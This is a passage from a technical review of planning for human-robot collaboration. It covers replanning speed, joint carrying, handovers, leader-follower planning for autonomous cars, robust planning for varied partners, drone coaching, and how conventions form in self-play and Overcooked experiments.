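| Comparison | Time saved per round | Difference in ratings (7-point scale) |
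|---|---|---|
| Reactive over fixed | 0.52 s | 0.72 |
| Predictive (inferred goal) over reactive | 0.47 s | 0.91 |
| Predictive (known goal) over reactive | 0.69 s | 1.44 |

The ratings combine questions about fluency, contribution, trust, capability and how well the robot perceived the person's goals. Every nine rounds, participants also said which robot they would rather work with. They preferred the reactive robot to the fixed one and the predictive robot to both, and their preference for the predictive robot grew with experience.

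Part of the reason is probably that people notice when a partner keeps going for the same job as them. According to a footnote, both agents went for the same single-agent job 18.1 per cent of the time with the fixed robot, 14.6 per cent with the reactive robot, 8.6 per cent with the robot that inferred goals and 1.5 per cent with the one that knew them.

The robot's wrong beliefs did surprisingly little harm. A robot that was wrong more than a quarter of the time still saved about two-thirds as much time as one that was never wrong. The line example suggests why. Suppose the person takes one step right and then changes course for 0. The robot has wrongly turned left and has to turn again, but it still reaches 11 at step 7, when the person reaches 0. The schedule has enough slack to absorb this short mistake, but two more steps of wrong belief would delay the team by four steps.

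Several features of the experiment favoured the shared reward. Participants earned a bonus of up to three cents a round for finishing fast, so their incentive nearly matched the robot's objective. They could see every job on the screen. The clock stopped while they chose, so time spent puzzling over the robot's behaviour did not count. The researchers had also picked the 15 layouts from 104 random ones because simulations predicted clear differences between the reactive and predictive robots, in both directions, so the half-second gains may not carry over to typical layouts.

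Nobody had to walk around a robot either, or worry about being hit by one. Liu and colleagues list the preset scooter paths as a limitation, along with the assumption that people plan optimally after their next job. They add that adaptation may be the wrong aim in some factories, where the schedule is fixed in advance and workers prefer the robot to lead.

### How long it takes to solve again

With a physical robot arm, the time needed to compute each solution can decide whether the replanning loop works at all. *Planning Human-Robot Co-manipulation with Human Motor Control Objectives* (Haninger and Peternel, 2024) presents a planner based on a model from movement science, in which people trade the benefit of arriving sooner against muscular effort, and greater effort makes the movement less accurate. The robot infers where someone is heading by fixing the part of the movement it has observed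 and optimising the rest. One solution took 0.04 seconds for a simulated arm with two joints, 0.2 seconds for motion in three dimensions, and 1.3 seconds with the full dynamics of a seven-jointed robot arm.

The reaching movements studied in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning* (Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson, 2016) lasted about a second, so a robot that needs 1.3 seconds to replan would respond after the hand had reached its target. Mainprice and colleagues instead used replanning to model the person. They learned a cost function from pairs of people assembling parts side by side, then predicted each reach by repeatedly replanning the motion of a simulated human body with 23 degrees of freedom. When the two partners got in each other's way, this was more accurate than a single prediction made at the start, which suggests that people also revise their movements as they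 go.

A robot can save computing time by looking less far ahead. *Towards Shared Embodied Intelligence in Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes ergoCub, a humanoid that lifts loads together with a person. Its innermost control loop solves one constrained optimisation that includes the physics of both bodies, but only for the present instant, because the loop has to run at high frequency. Separate layers plan and adjust the trajectory.

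A planner that schedules work for a whole shift has more time to compute. Sandrini, Faroni and Pedrocchi (2025), in *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts*, computed who does what and when for a robot arm that tests circuit boards while a person takes apart a laptop. A safety system slows or stops the arm when the person comes close, so a robot task takes longer alongside some human tasks than others. The researchers learned these slowdowns from 30 earlier runs and included them in the plan. With 15 participants, the whole job took 154.6 seconds on average, 14.7 per cent less than with a planner that ignored the slowdowns. The person and the arm were within 40 centimetres of each other in 0.85 per cent of the measurements, compared with 15.95 per cent with the other planner.

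Both planners scheduled the person and the robot together, so the gain comes from a better model of how the two agents affect each other and is not evidence for joint planning in general. For simulated jobs of around 20 tasks, the solver ran for 192 to 240 seconds and guaranteed only a plan within about 8 to 11 per cent of the best. A simplified version took 18 to 42 seconds, and in the experiment it lost about half a percentage point for each second it added to the job. Neither is fast enough to respond to someone who picks up the wrong part, and Sandrini and colleagues leave replanning to future work.

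Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026), in *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, replan between rounds of a repeated task. Their system, RAPIDDS, searches over the person's schedule, the robot's schedule and the robot's motions together, and minimises

$$\text{total time} + \gamma \times \text{closeness} + \lambda \times \text{repetition}.$$

The repetition term varies who does which job in the early rounds, so that the robot can learn how long the person takes on each job and where they move. In the main experiment, a person clamped a workpiece, a robot mixed paint from two trays, and either could apply the paint. The left tray was in the way of left-handed people, and the robot could not solve this by reacting quickly because it had to start mixing before it could see which hand the person would clamp with. After a few rounds, the robot had learned which hand the person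 used, and it emptied the left tray first for left-handers.

Each of the 32 participants did seven rounds with each of four versions of the system. Learning where people moved reduced the closeness penalty, and learning their speed reduced the time penalty. Participants preferred the versions that learned where they moved. The researchers had trained them to use a particular hand and to brush quickly or slowly, so their habits were steadier than most people's. RAPIDDS cannot yet handle a departure in the middle of a round, and Cuellar and colleagues suggest combining it with a planner that can.

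### Carrying an object together

Carrying an object together is a demanding test of replanning because both partners feel every disagreement through the object. In *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025) had 24 people carry a light stick past an obstacle with a slow mobile robot. Fifteen times a second, the robot planned 3.75 seconds ahead, executed the first action and planned again. It optimised only its own actions and assumed the person would keep their current velocity.

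This plain version succeeded in 88.9 per cent of 72 trials. It often drove straight at the obstacle and then tried to pass on the opposite side from the person. A second version inferred from both partners' movements whether the team was going left or right, and added a penalty for any remaining uncertainty. It swung wide early, which made its choice of side obvious, and succeeded in 98.6 per cent of trials in about the same time. Participants rated it as more competent and more fluent to work with. Left and right were equally good here, and such ties also cause problems for coupled planning in the cooking game Overcooked.

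A planner can also learn the joint trajectory from people instead of deriving it from a reward. In *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, Yang and Mavrogiannis (2026) trained a model on recordings of 31 pairs of people carrying a stretcher-like load. The model predicts how a team would move the load over the next second, given the last three seconds of movement and a planned route. Twenty times a second, the robot, PROACT, makes a new prediction, follows its first step, and adds a correction in the direction the person is pushing.

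Six members of the research group carried a storage box around corners with PROACT and with two alternatives, for 108 trials in total. One alternative only yielded to the person's pushes. The other replaced the learned prediction with a plan that maximised a hand-written reward for progress, smoothness and staying on the route.

| Robot | Time | Average force | Work done through the grip |
|---|---|---|---|
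| Only yields to pushes | 20.1 s | 13.4 N | 115.4 J |
| Hand-written reward | 18.8 s | 9.3 N | 59.2 J |
| Learned prediction (PROACT) | 17.5 s | 8.2 N | 47.1 J |

Most of the reduction in work comes from having any joint plan. The robot that only yielded tended to get stuck in corners, and people had to pull it out. The learned model's further advantage is smaller and could shrink in a larger trial, since the six users all came from one laboratory. However, recordings of two people carrying the same kind of load provide independent support for it. The learned model predicted their movements better than the hand-written reward did, because that reward favoured rapid progress and had no term for the ways the people slowed down and sped up. The two people shared a goal, could feel each other's movements and were presumably trying to cooperate, but they still did not follow the plan that was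 optimal for the hand-written reward.

In all these trials the robot had to infer the person's intentions from movement, although people can also talk. In *Safe and Interpretable Multimodal Path Planning for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026), ten participants carried objects through four floor plans with a mobile robot. When the robot adjusted its path to their instructions, 70 per cent of the attempts succeeded, compared with 20 per cent with the planner alone.

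## Planning around how the person will respond

A person's next action often depends on what the robot does first, but Liu and colleagues' predictive robot treated the person's next job as already fixed and tried to infer it. Someone taking a mug from a gripper has to grasp whatever part the gripper leaves free, and a driver may brake because another car has pulled in ahead. A robot that models this dependence can choose an action partly for the response it is likely to produce.

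Prediction without a model of how the person will respond can work well for a short, simple movement. The robot in *Optimal Motion Prediction for Human-to-Robot Handovers* forecast a person's reach from camera images and intercepted the hand in 88.6 per cent of trials, 0.63 seconds before it would have reached its final position. However, the participants used to validate the forecasts were blindfolded, so they could not see the robot and adjust to it as people normally can during a handover.

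To plan around a response, the robot solves one maximisation inside another. For each sequence of actions $\mathbf{u}_R$ that it might carry out, it works out what the person would do. It then picks the sequence that leads to the highest reward once the person has responded:

$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H), \qquad \mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)\big).$$

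Under perfect collaboration, the planner could pick any pair of robot and human actions. Now it picks only the robot's actions, and the person's actions follow in response. Dragan calls this an underactuated system, an engineering term for a machine with fewer motors than ways of moving. In a crane, for example, the operator drives the trolley while the load swings freely on its cable. A skilled operator can still bring the load to rest in the right place by moving the trolley. The robot influences the person in roughly this way, except that physics determines how the load swings, while a person can do something the model didn't predict.

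If the two rewards are equal and the person optimises over the whole horizon, the nested form gives the same result as joint planning, because finding the person's best response to every robot plan and then choosing the best robot plan amounts to finding the best pair. The nested form also settles ties between equally good pairs, as long as the person can see which plan the robot has chosen. The results differ only if the person plans less well than the robot or has a different reward.

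### A partner who looks one step ahead

Dragan first keeps the shared reward and makes the person short-sighted. At each step, the person sees the robot's action and does whatever scores best at that step:

$$u_H^{t*}(u_R^t) = \arg\max_{u_H^t} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t).$$

Such a person is also easier to plan for, because their response depends only on the current state and the robot's current action. The planner can treat that response as part of how the scene changes and search over the robot's actions alone.

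Suppose a robot holds out a mug that a person will put on a shelf. The robot can hold the mug in two ways, A or B. Each hold leaves the person two possible grasps, one comfortable for taking the mug and one awkward. Each number below is the strain of taking the mug plus the strain of putting it down.

| | Comfortable grasp | Awkward grasp |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold A** | 1 + 9 = 10 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| **Hold B** | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

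A planner that assumes perfect collaboration finds the lowest total, 5, and chooses hold A. The person, who isn't thinking about the shelf yet, takes the grasp that adds 1 to the total rather than the one that adds 3. At the shelf they have to twist their arm, and the total comes to 10. A planner that expects the person to be short-sighted compares 10 for hold A with 6 for hold B and chooses B, because it can't make the person carry out the plan that totals 5.

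Dragan describes a study in which people took an object from a robot and placed it at a goal. The robot held the object so that the person's easiest grasp at the handover was as close as possible to the best grasp for the whole task. People still chose their own grasp, but this guided them towards one that suited the goal, when their first choice might otherwise have left them twisting an arm or changing grip.

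In the mug example, hold B is also a fairly safe choice if the model is wrong about some people. A far-sighted person would take the awkward grasp from hold A, at a cost of 5, and the comfortable one from hold B, at a cost of 6. Hold B therefore raises the cost by 1 for a far-sighted person and lowers it by 4 for a short-sighted one. If the robot can't tell which kind of person it is serving, hold B is better on average unless more than 80 per cent of people are far-sighted.

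Real people probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a person counts later strain at a fraction $\delta$ of its full value. From hold A, they take the comfortable grasp if $1 + 9\delta < 3 + 2\delta$, or $\delta < 2/7$. Someone who weights strain at the shelf a third as much as immediate strain would choose the awkward grasp, which would make hold A the better hold. A robot that can talk could also mention the shelf before it lets go of the mug.

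The costs themselves are another weak point. Bestick, Pandya and colleagues, in *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, a follow-up that Dragan co-wrote, admit that in their earlier handover work they had simply written down a cost that seemed reasonable. It might be wrong even for an average person, and an injury or a stiff joint could make it wrong by a lot. In the follow-up, each person has a neutral arm pose $q^*$, and discomfort grows with the squared distance from it, with a separate weight for each joint:

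$$C(q) = \sum_j w_j\,(q_j - q_j^*)^2, \qquad P(q \mid Q) = \frac{e^{-C(q)}}{\sum_{q' \in Q} e^{-C(q')}}.$$

Here $Q$ is the set of arm poses from which the person can take the object, given how the robot holds it. The person makes a noisily rational choice from $Q$. If people choose this way in the mug example, they take the comfortable grasp 88 per cent of the time with either hold. The expected cost is then 9.4 for hold A and 6.4 for hold B, so a little randomness does not change the robot's choice.

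Bestick and colleagues let the robot estimate the neutral pose and the joint weights from the grasps people chose. In simulations with a two-jointed arm, a robot that always offered the hold it estimated to be most comfortable failed to find the right weights, so always putting comfort first may keep a robot from learning what its partner finds comfortable. Offering more informative holds worked better but was somewhat less comfortable.

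People's responses can also change within minutes. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) cites an experiment in which a robot arm handed a cup to each participant four times in a row, and people adapted their movements to the robot over the handovers. A response model fitted to first encounters may be out of date by the fourth handover. The change could help the robot if people learn to look ahead to the shelf, or it could undo a plan that relied on them not looking ahead.

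### A driver with a reward of their own

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) replaced the shared reward with a different one for the human driver, which the car knows. They obtained it by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. The recordings came from a driving simulator (Sadigh, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*). The reward was a weighted sum of features such as the distances to other cars, lane boundaries and the edge of the road.

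When the car and driver have different rewards, the car can't avoid circular predictions by planning for both at once. Sadigh and colleagues remove the circularity by assuming that the driver computes a best response to the car's plan, without trying to change that plan. The car looks for the plan that gives it the most reward, given the driver's best response, and replans after each action. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game, with the car as leader.

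The nested formula assumes that the driver knows and responds to the car's entire sequence of actions, including those it hasn't carried out yet. A real driver who sees a car drift towards the lane marking has to guess what it will do next. This is easy when the car plans only a second or two ahead, but much harder when its plan includes several manoeuvres.

Many autonomous cars treat other cars as moving obstacles and plan to stay out of their way. In a lane change that Sadigh and colleagues use for comparison, such a car merges behind the human driver, while theirs merges ahead because it expects the driver to brake. At a four-way stop, when its reward favours letting the other driver go first, their car backs up slightly. This makes it safer for the driver to go, and most people would read it as an invitation. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues,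 2018) adds a car that inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go.

The planner found these movements, which nobody had programmed as signals, because they changed the driver's best response in ways that increased the car's reward. The same search also produced a car that blocked two lanes to push a driver into a third. The method itself gives no weight to what the other driver wants, so whether the car seems courteous or bullying depends on the reward its designer chose.

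People also drove against the planner in a simulator. According to Dragan, the car earned significantly more reward when it planned around the driver's response than when it treated the driver as an obstacle. This is good evidence that the response model was accurate enough to be useful, because a badly wrong model would have led the car into plans that failed. But a higher reward for the car doesn't mean the driver benefited, as it would for the person in a handover with a shared reward, because a car can raise its own reward by making other people brake.

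The most serious objection is that drivers also try to influence the car. Take again the merge that saves the car 4 seconds and delays the driver behind by 1, and suppose that a near-collision is as bad for each of them as losing 50 seconds. Each cell lists the car's reward first.

| | Driver brakes | Driver keeps their speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Car merges** | 4, −1 | −50, −50 |
| **Car waits** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

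If the car merges, the driver's best response is to brake, so a car that plans as the leader will merge. But if the car waits, the driver's best response is to keep their speed, and this outcome is also an equilibrium. A driver who expects the car to give way can act as the leader too by closing the gap early, and if the car then merges, both lose 50.

Merging is worthwhile on average only if the driver brakes at least 92.6 per cent of the time. A response model that predicts braking and is right nine times out of ten is therefore not accurate enough to justify merging, unless the car can still abandon the merge. Replanning and estimating early whether the driver will yield both help.

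Sadigh acknowledges that the car and the person influence each other, and presents the leader-follower game as an approximation. The approximation is probably good for a single encounter with a stranger who has a second to react. But commuters who meet the same kind of car every morning have time to learn what makes it give way, and a simulator study of people who have just met the car would not detect that learning.

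### Planning for many possible people

All these planners need a model of how the person will respond. Haninger and Peternel based part of theirs on experiments with people who reached for things alone. A long reach starts with a fast, rough movement and ends with slower corrections. They proposed that the robot lead the fast part of a shared movement and give the person control at the point where someone reaching alone would start to correct. They expect the findings to carry over to work with a robot, which is plausible for arm movements. It is harder to learn how people divide up jobs by watching them work alone, because what a cooperative person does depends on the help they expect, and the designer hasn't yet planned how the robot will help.

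*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by considering what the person would do if they could also control the robot. The test task takes place on a grid of twelve cells, with a broken device in each of the two top corners. To repair one, the person must fetch a component from a toolbox, and then the person and the robot must work together at the device. The robot must also maintain a third device on its own. It can see where the person is, but not whether they are carrying a component.

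The researchers first solved the joint problem as if the person controlled both agents and saw everything that either of them sees. The solution gives a value $Q(b, a_H, a_R)$ to each pair of actions under the current belief $b$ about the scene. They then took control of the robot away from the simulated person, whose own action follows the probabilities

$$P(a_H \mid b) = \frac{\sum_{a_R} e^{Q(b, a_H, a_R)/T}}{\sum_{a_H'} \sum_{a_R} e^{Q(b, a_H', a_R)/T}}.$$

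The temperature $T$ corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the noisily rational model, so a higher $T$ means the person behaves more erratically. The program stores the result as a kind of flow chart, with up to 600 nodes, of what the person may do after each observation.

You et al. made one such chart for a person who prefers to repair the left device first and another for a person who prefers the right, and gave each a probability of one half. The robot can't see which chart the person is following or how far along it they are, so it must infer both while acting. Its policy is the best response to the mixture. With $T = 0.3$, for example, the robot goes to the left device and waits there while the person fetches a component. If the person then heads for the right-hand corner, the robot goes there instead. The policy is robust in that it does well on average over many possible people, but it has no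 worst-case guarantee.

The researchers tested the policies on 150 simulated people, all generated with $T = 0.5$, and then had ten real people play the task as a computer game. Each participant played eight rounds with each of three robots, in random order. Participants knew they had 30 steps to get every device working, but not how the program scored their actions.

| Robot's assumption about the person | Success with simulated people | Success with participants |
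|---|---|---|
| Follows their half of a joint plan | 0% | not tested |
| Takes only the best actions ($T = 0$) | 14% | 16% |
| Sometimes takes worse actions ($T = 0.3$) | 79% | 81% |
| Takes worse actions more often ($T = 0.5$) | 87% | 75% |

The joint plan in the top row assumes that both agents have agreed on their roles beforehand, and it never succeeded with people who had not. The robot with $T = 0$ did poorly because participants often forgot to pick up a component and had to go back to the toolbox. It had planned only for the best actions, so it got stuck repeating itself. The other two robots had planned for many possible mistakes, so they usually recovered, although nobody had specifically programmed them to handle this one.

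The results with real people don't show which of the two higher temperatures is better. The difference between 81 and 75 per cent is only about five rounds out of 80. Six participants felt most comfortable with the robot at $T = 0.3$, four with the one at $T = 0.5$, and none with the one at $T = 0$. These results suggest that a robot should expect a fair number of mistakes, and that the exact number matters less.

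The experiment is also a better test of how the robots cope with slips than of how they cope with hidden goals, because the researchers did not give participants a reason to prefer the left or the right device. The method also takes a lot of computation. Preparing the policy on a laptop took 38 minutes for $T = 0.3$ and 108 minutes for $T = 0.5$ in a world of only twelve cells, and the number of states grows with the square of the number of cells. You et al. name scale as the main obstacle. Other researchers instead fit the model of the person to recorded human play.

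### When the person learns from the help

A robot that always offers the mug with hold B spares people some strain, but they never find out that the comfortable grasp from hold A ends badly. Without the robot, they may be no better at planning for the shelf than before. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) address this kind of response in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*. Their system coaches people who are learning to race a drone through gates in a simulator, using the view from the drone's camera.

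The coach shares the controls. On each control axis, the drone carries out

$$a = \lambda\,a_{\text{expert}} + (1 - \lambda)\,a_{\text{learner}},$$

where $a_{\text{expert}}$ comes from an AI pilot that already flies well. With $\lambda$ at 1 the learner is a passenger, and with $\lambda$ at 0 they are on their own. A coach that maximised present performance would keep $\lambda$ high, and the learner might never improve. Wang and colleagues therefore reward the coach for how well the learner would fly if it stopped helping at that moment.

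Because the coach can't keep stopping to check whether the learner has improved, the researchers trained it in simulation to increase the learner's skill. The simulated learner is noisily rational and becomes more reliable as their skill rises. The researchers assumed that success is most likely to improve a novice, while failure is more likely to teach someone who already flies fairly well. Since these tendencies might not hold equally for everyone, they varied their strength across simulated learners, for much the same reason that You and colleagues planned for a range of people. With a real learner, the coach estimates skill from the way they fly and adjusts its help to match.

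In a study with 33 people, those who trained with this coach for 40 minutes cut their lap times by 27.9 per cent on average. With two other AI coaches, the reductions were 11.3 and 6.2 per cent. The learners themselves flew better, which is stronger evidence of a benefit to the person than the higher reward that Sadigh and colleagues' car obtained for itself. The results also suggest that a rough model of how people learn can be good enough to plan with, at least over 40 minutes in a simulator.

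Wang and colleagues describe coaching a drone pilot as a non-cooperative game, because the learner wants a good lap now and the coach wants the learner to fly well alone later. This is accurate if the learner cares only about the current lap. But someone who signs up for lessons presumably wants to fly well alone too, in which case the coach and learner have the same reward over a longer horizon. The designer still has to find out which kind of learner the coach is teaching, because someone who only wants to get the drone through the gates would have good reason to resent a coach that lets it crash.

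## Choosing among equally good plans: how conventions form and fail

A robot can plan around a person's response only if the person sees what the robot is doing in time to react. When both have to move at the same moment, a shared reward may not determine what each should do, even if both plan perfectly.

Suppose a robot and a person are walking towards each other along a corridor. Each can keep to their own right or their own left. If both keep right, or both keep left, they pass and the team earns 1 point. If they choose differently, they end up face to face and earn 0. Both ways of passing are equilibria with the highest possible reward, so the reward gives no reason to prefer either. Each is a convention, a joint strategy that works because both partners expect it. If there are $k$ equally good conventions and each agent picks one at random, the probability that they match is

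$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{k} = \frac{1}{k}.$$

In the corridor, the chance that both partners choose the same plan is one half. The chance falls quickly when a task contains several such choices. Two partners who each make five left-or-right choices independently and at random will agree on all five once in 32 attempts, on average.

Replanning doesn't necessarily help. If the robot and the person both respond to the blockage by switching sides, they block each other again, as people sometimes do in corridors. If each instead picks a side at random after every failure, they need two attempts on average, or $k$ with $k$ conventions.

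### Focal points and precedents

People often do much better than chance at such problems. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if their partner named the same. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. When he asked where and when they would meet someone in New York without having arranged it, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called an option a focal point if it stands out so clearly that each person expects the other to choose it and to expect the same of them.

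A good focal point has to be unique as well as prominent. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and would have met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. Schelling adds that with three equally prominent houses, two people who each go to a house have one chance in three of meeting, in line with the $1/k$ rule.

Schelling called his sample unscientific, so the percentages are rough. A robot that always says heads would match 86 per cent of those 42 people. If it instead said heads 86 per cent of the time, it would match only 76 per cent of them on average. The robot should therefore always pick the most popular option. But it's hard to know which option that is, because what stands out depends on who is looking. For example, a planning program may break ties by the order in which its programmer listed the actions, and the person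 in the corridor can't see that list.

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), used Schelling's work to explain how a group can come to share a rule that nobody agreed on. When two people solve a coordination problem once, perhaps by luck, that success makes the solution stand out the next time, so each expects the other to repeat it. Each success adds another precedent, until people follow the rule because they expect everyone else to. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, and stresses that a convention is arbitrary, meaning that it could have been different.

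A single precedent can be ambiguous. Lewis's example is a telephone call that gets cut off. Yesterday I called you, the line went dead, and I called back. Today you call me and it happens again. Should I call back, since I did so yesterday, or should you, since the original caller did? A robot has the same difficulty in the corridor. Suppose it was heading north when it met a person on Monday, and it kept right, which was also the side with the windows. On the way back south, "keep right" and "keep to the windows" lead to opposite sides, and the robot can't tell which rule the person took from Monday's meeting. A few meetings in both directions would resolve the ambiguity.

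Lewis also points out that following a convention is worthwhile only if one is confident enough that the other person will follow it, and that the confidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose that in the corridor a collision scores −9 points, passing smoothly scores 1, and stopping to let the person choose a side scores 0. Keeping right is then worthwhile for the robot only if the person keeps right more than 90 per cent of the time. A habit as strong as the preference for heads in Schelling's sample would not be enough, so the robot should stop or announce which side it will take. Lewis considers explicit agreement an especially effective way to produce matching expectations.

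### How self-play settles on a side

Self-play, which trains an agent with copies of itself as partners, easily solves the corridor problem, but chance determines which side the agent learns to keep to. Let $p$ be the probability that the current policy keeps right. Because the partner is a copy, keeping right earns $p$ on average and keeping left earns $1-p$. At $p = 0.5$ the two are equal, but training relies on a limited number of encounters, so chance soon moves $p$ to, say, 0.52. Keeping right now earns 0.52 and keeping left 0.48, so training raises $p$, which makes keeping right better still, until $p$ is close to 1. If chance had first moved $p$ below 0.5, it would have ended close to 0.

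In both cases the copies always pass each other, so the self-play score is perfect. The problem shows up in cross-play, which tests an agent with partners from separate training runs. About half the runs produce agents that keep right and the rest produce agents that keep left, so the average cross-play score is 0.5.

Longer games allow stranger conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players cannot see their own cards and rely on a limited number of hints from their partners. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable, a convention no human partner would understand immediately.

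Self-play had nevertheless produced programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft, although those programs had also never played a human in training. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small game trees, in which the program moves first and the person replies. In the competitive game, the program assumes the person will choose the reply that is worst for it, so it goes right, which would earn it 3 points. The person chooses a weaker reply, and the program gets 7. In the common-payoff game, where both players receive the same score, the program assumes the person will choose the best reply and goes left for 8 points, but the person chooses the other reply and both get 1.

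The same thing happens whatever the numbers are. Let $R(a, h)$ be the program's reward when it plays $a$ and the person replies $h$. For the program's chosen action $a^*$ and any reply $h$,

$$\underbrace{\min_{h'} R(a^*, h')}_{\text{expected from an opponent}} \;\le\; R(a^*, h) \;\le\; \underbrace{\max_{h'} R(a^*, h')}_{\text{expected from a partner}}.$$

An opponent's mistake can therefore only raise the program's payoff above the predicted value, whereas a partner's mistake can only lower it. In a common-payoff game, the payoff can also fall short when neither side makes a mistake. If a person keeps left in a corridor and an oncoming robot keeps right, they block each other, although both choices are equally rational.

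### The Overcooked experiment

To test whether this matters in practice, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which has since become a standard test of cooperation with people. Two chefs share a kitchen laid out on a grid. At each time step a chef can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. The five kitchens pose different problems:

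- Cramped Room is so small that the chefs easily bump into each other.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each chef is better placed for some jobs than for others.
- In Coordination Ring, the chefs have to travel between opposite corners around a loop.
- In Forced Coordination, neither chef can serve a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, the best strategy is to pass onions over a counter, which few people think of at first.

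The researchers trained one kind of agent by self-play. They trained another in a small population of agents that practised with one another, and they regularly replaced the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. They also tested coupled planning, which is joint planning with replanning after every step.

For the agents designed to work with people, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing, dropped the games with very low scores, and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They split the recordings in two and fitted a model to each half by behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict a player's next action from the state of the game. One model served as a training partner for the agents, and the other, called the human proxy, stood in for a person in the tests. Agents trained with the first model had therefore never played with the proxy before the tests.

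The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the proxy. They struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did better than either, and an agent trained with the proxy itself did better still.

Coupled planning was feasible in only two kitchens, where it beat the learned agents when paired with itself. Its score also fell sharply when it was paired with the proxy. Ties between equally good plans may have contributed, but Carroll and colleagues thought much of the fall came from the planner's assumption that its partner would move optimally, when people play much more slowly. A planner that knew exactly how the proxy would act did well. One that relied on the other human model often got stuck in a loop with the proxy, because each always responded to a given state with the same action.

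### Sixty people in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. An analysis of variance found a significant effect of agent type ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < .01$). In follow-up comparisons, the agent trained with the human model beat the self-play agent ($p = .01$) and the population-trained agent ($p < .01$). The researchers did not test coupled planning with people.

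The corridor problem also occurred in Coordination Ring, where the layout is a loop. For any given part of the task, the self-play and population-trained agents usually expected both chefs to go in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no such preference, so the agents kept running into them until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model kept to the shorter route when fetching soup, but tended to adapt to the person's direction when carrying onions. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots, and waited for soup from it while the person filled the other.

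Training with a human model helped less with real people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even when someone stood in the way. People learned to keep out of its path, something the proxy could not learn. A robot and a person can therefore score well together even when the person does all the adapting, so evaluations should consider who gives way as well as the total score.

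Some participants did not share the reward. They watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out what would break it, since they knew they were playing with an AI. The researchers excluded these games and faulty ones, 41 in total. When they put the uncooperative games back in, the advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance ($p = .06$), while the advantage over the population-trained agent remained. Excluding uncooperative games is reasonable for measuring how well agents work with willing partners, but a robot in a public place will also meet people who block it to see what it does.

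### Unfamiliar states or clashing conventions?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results, that training with the human model might simply expose an agent to more situations because the model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent. They thought this unlikely, partly because the population-trained agents, which should have been more robust, also failed. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly in *OvercookedV2* and found that encountering too few situations in training explains much of the failure in cross-play.

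They illustrate it with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one for a cat and an odd-numbered one for a dog, and Bob has to name the animal from the bulb that lights up. Bob can always answer correctly by checking whether the number is even or odd, so the players don't need a convention about buttons. Yet agents trained by self-play fail with new partners, because each Alice settles on a few buttons and her Bob never learns what to do when other bulbs light up. When the researchers trained Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he answered correctly with every partner.

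In Overcooked, ten agents trained separately. At intervals they played in pairs, and the situations that arose were recorded as starting points for more self-play. Because the agents never trained together, they could not develop conventions with one another, but they still practised in situations that other partners' habits had created.

| Kitchen | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Gap | Gap after training on more states |
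|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the gap, and that the original Overcooked is a poor test of coordination with new partners. Their case is strong for Forced Coordination, where nearly nine-tenths of the gap disappears. In Coordination Ring, the kitchen most like the corridor, 60 per cent of the gap remains, or more than three soups a game. Differences in skill may explain some of that, because the extra training led some agents to a faster strategy that others never found. But Gessler and colleagues themselves suspect that this kitchen has two equally viable strategies.

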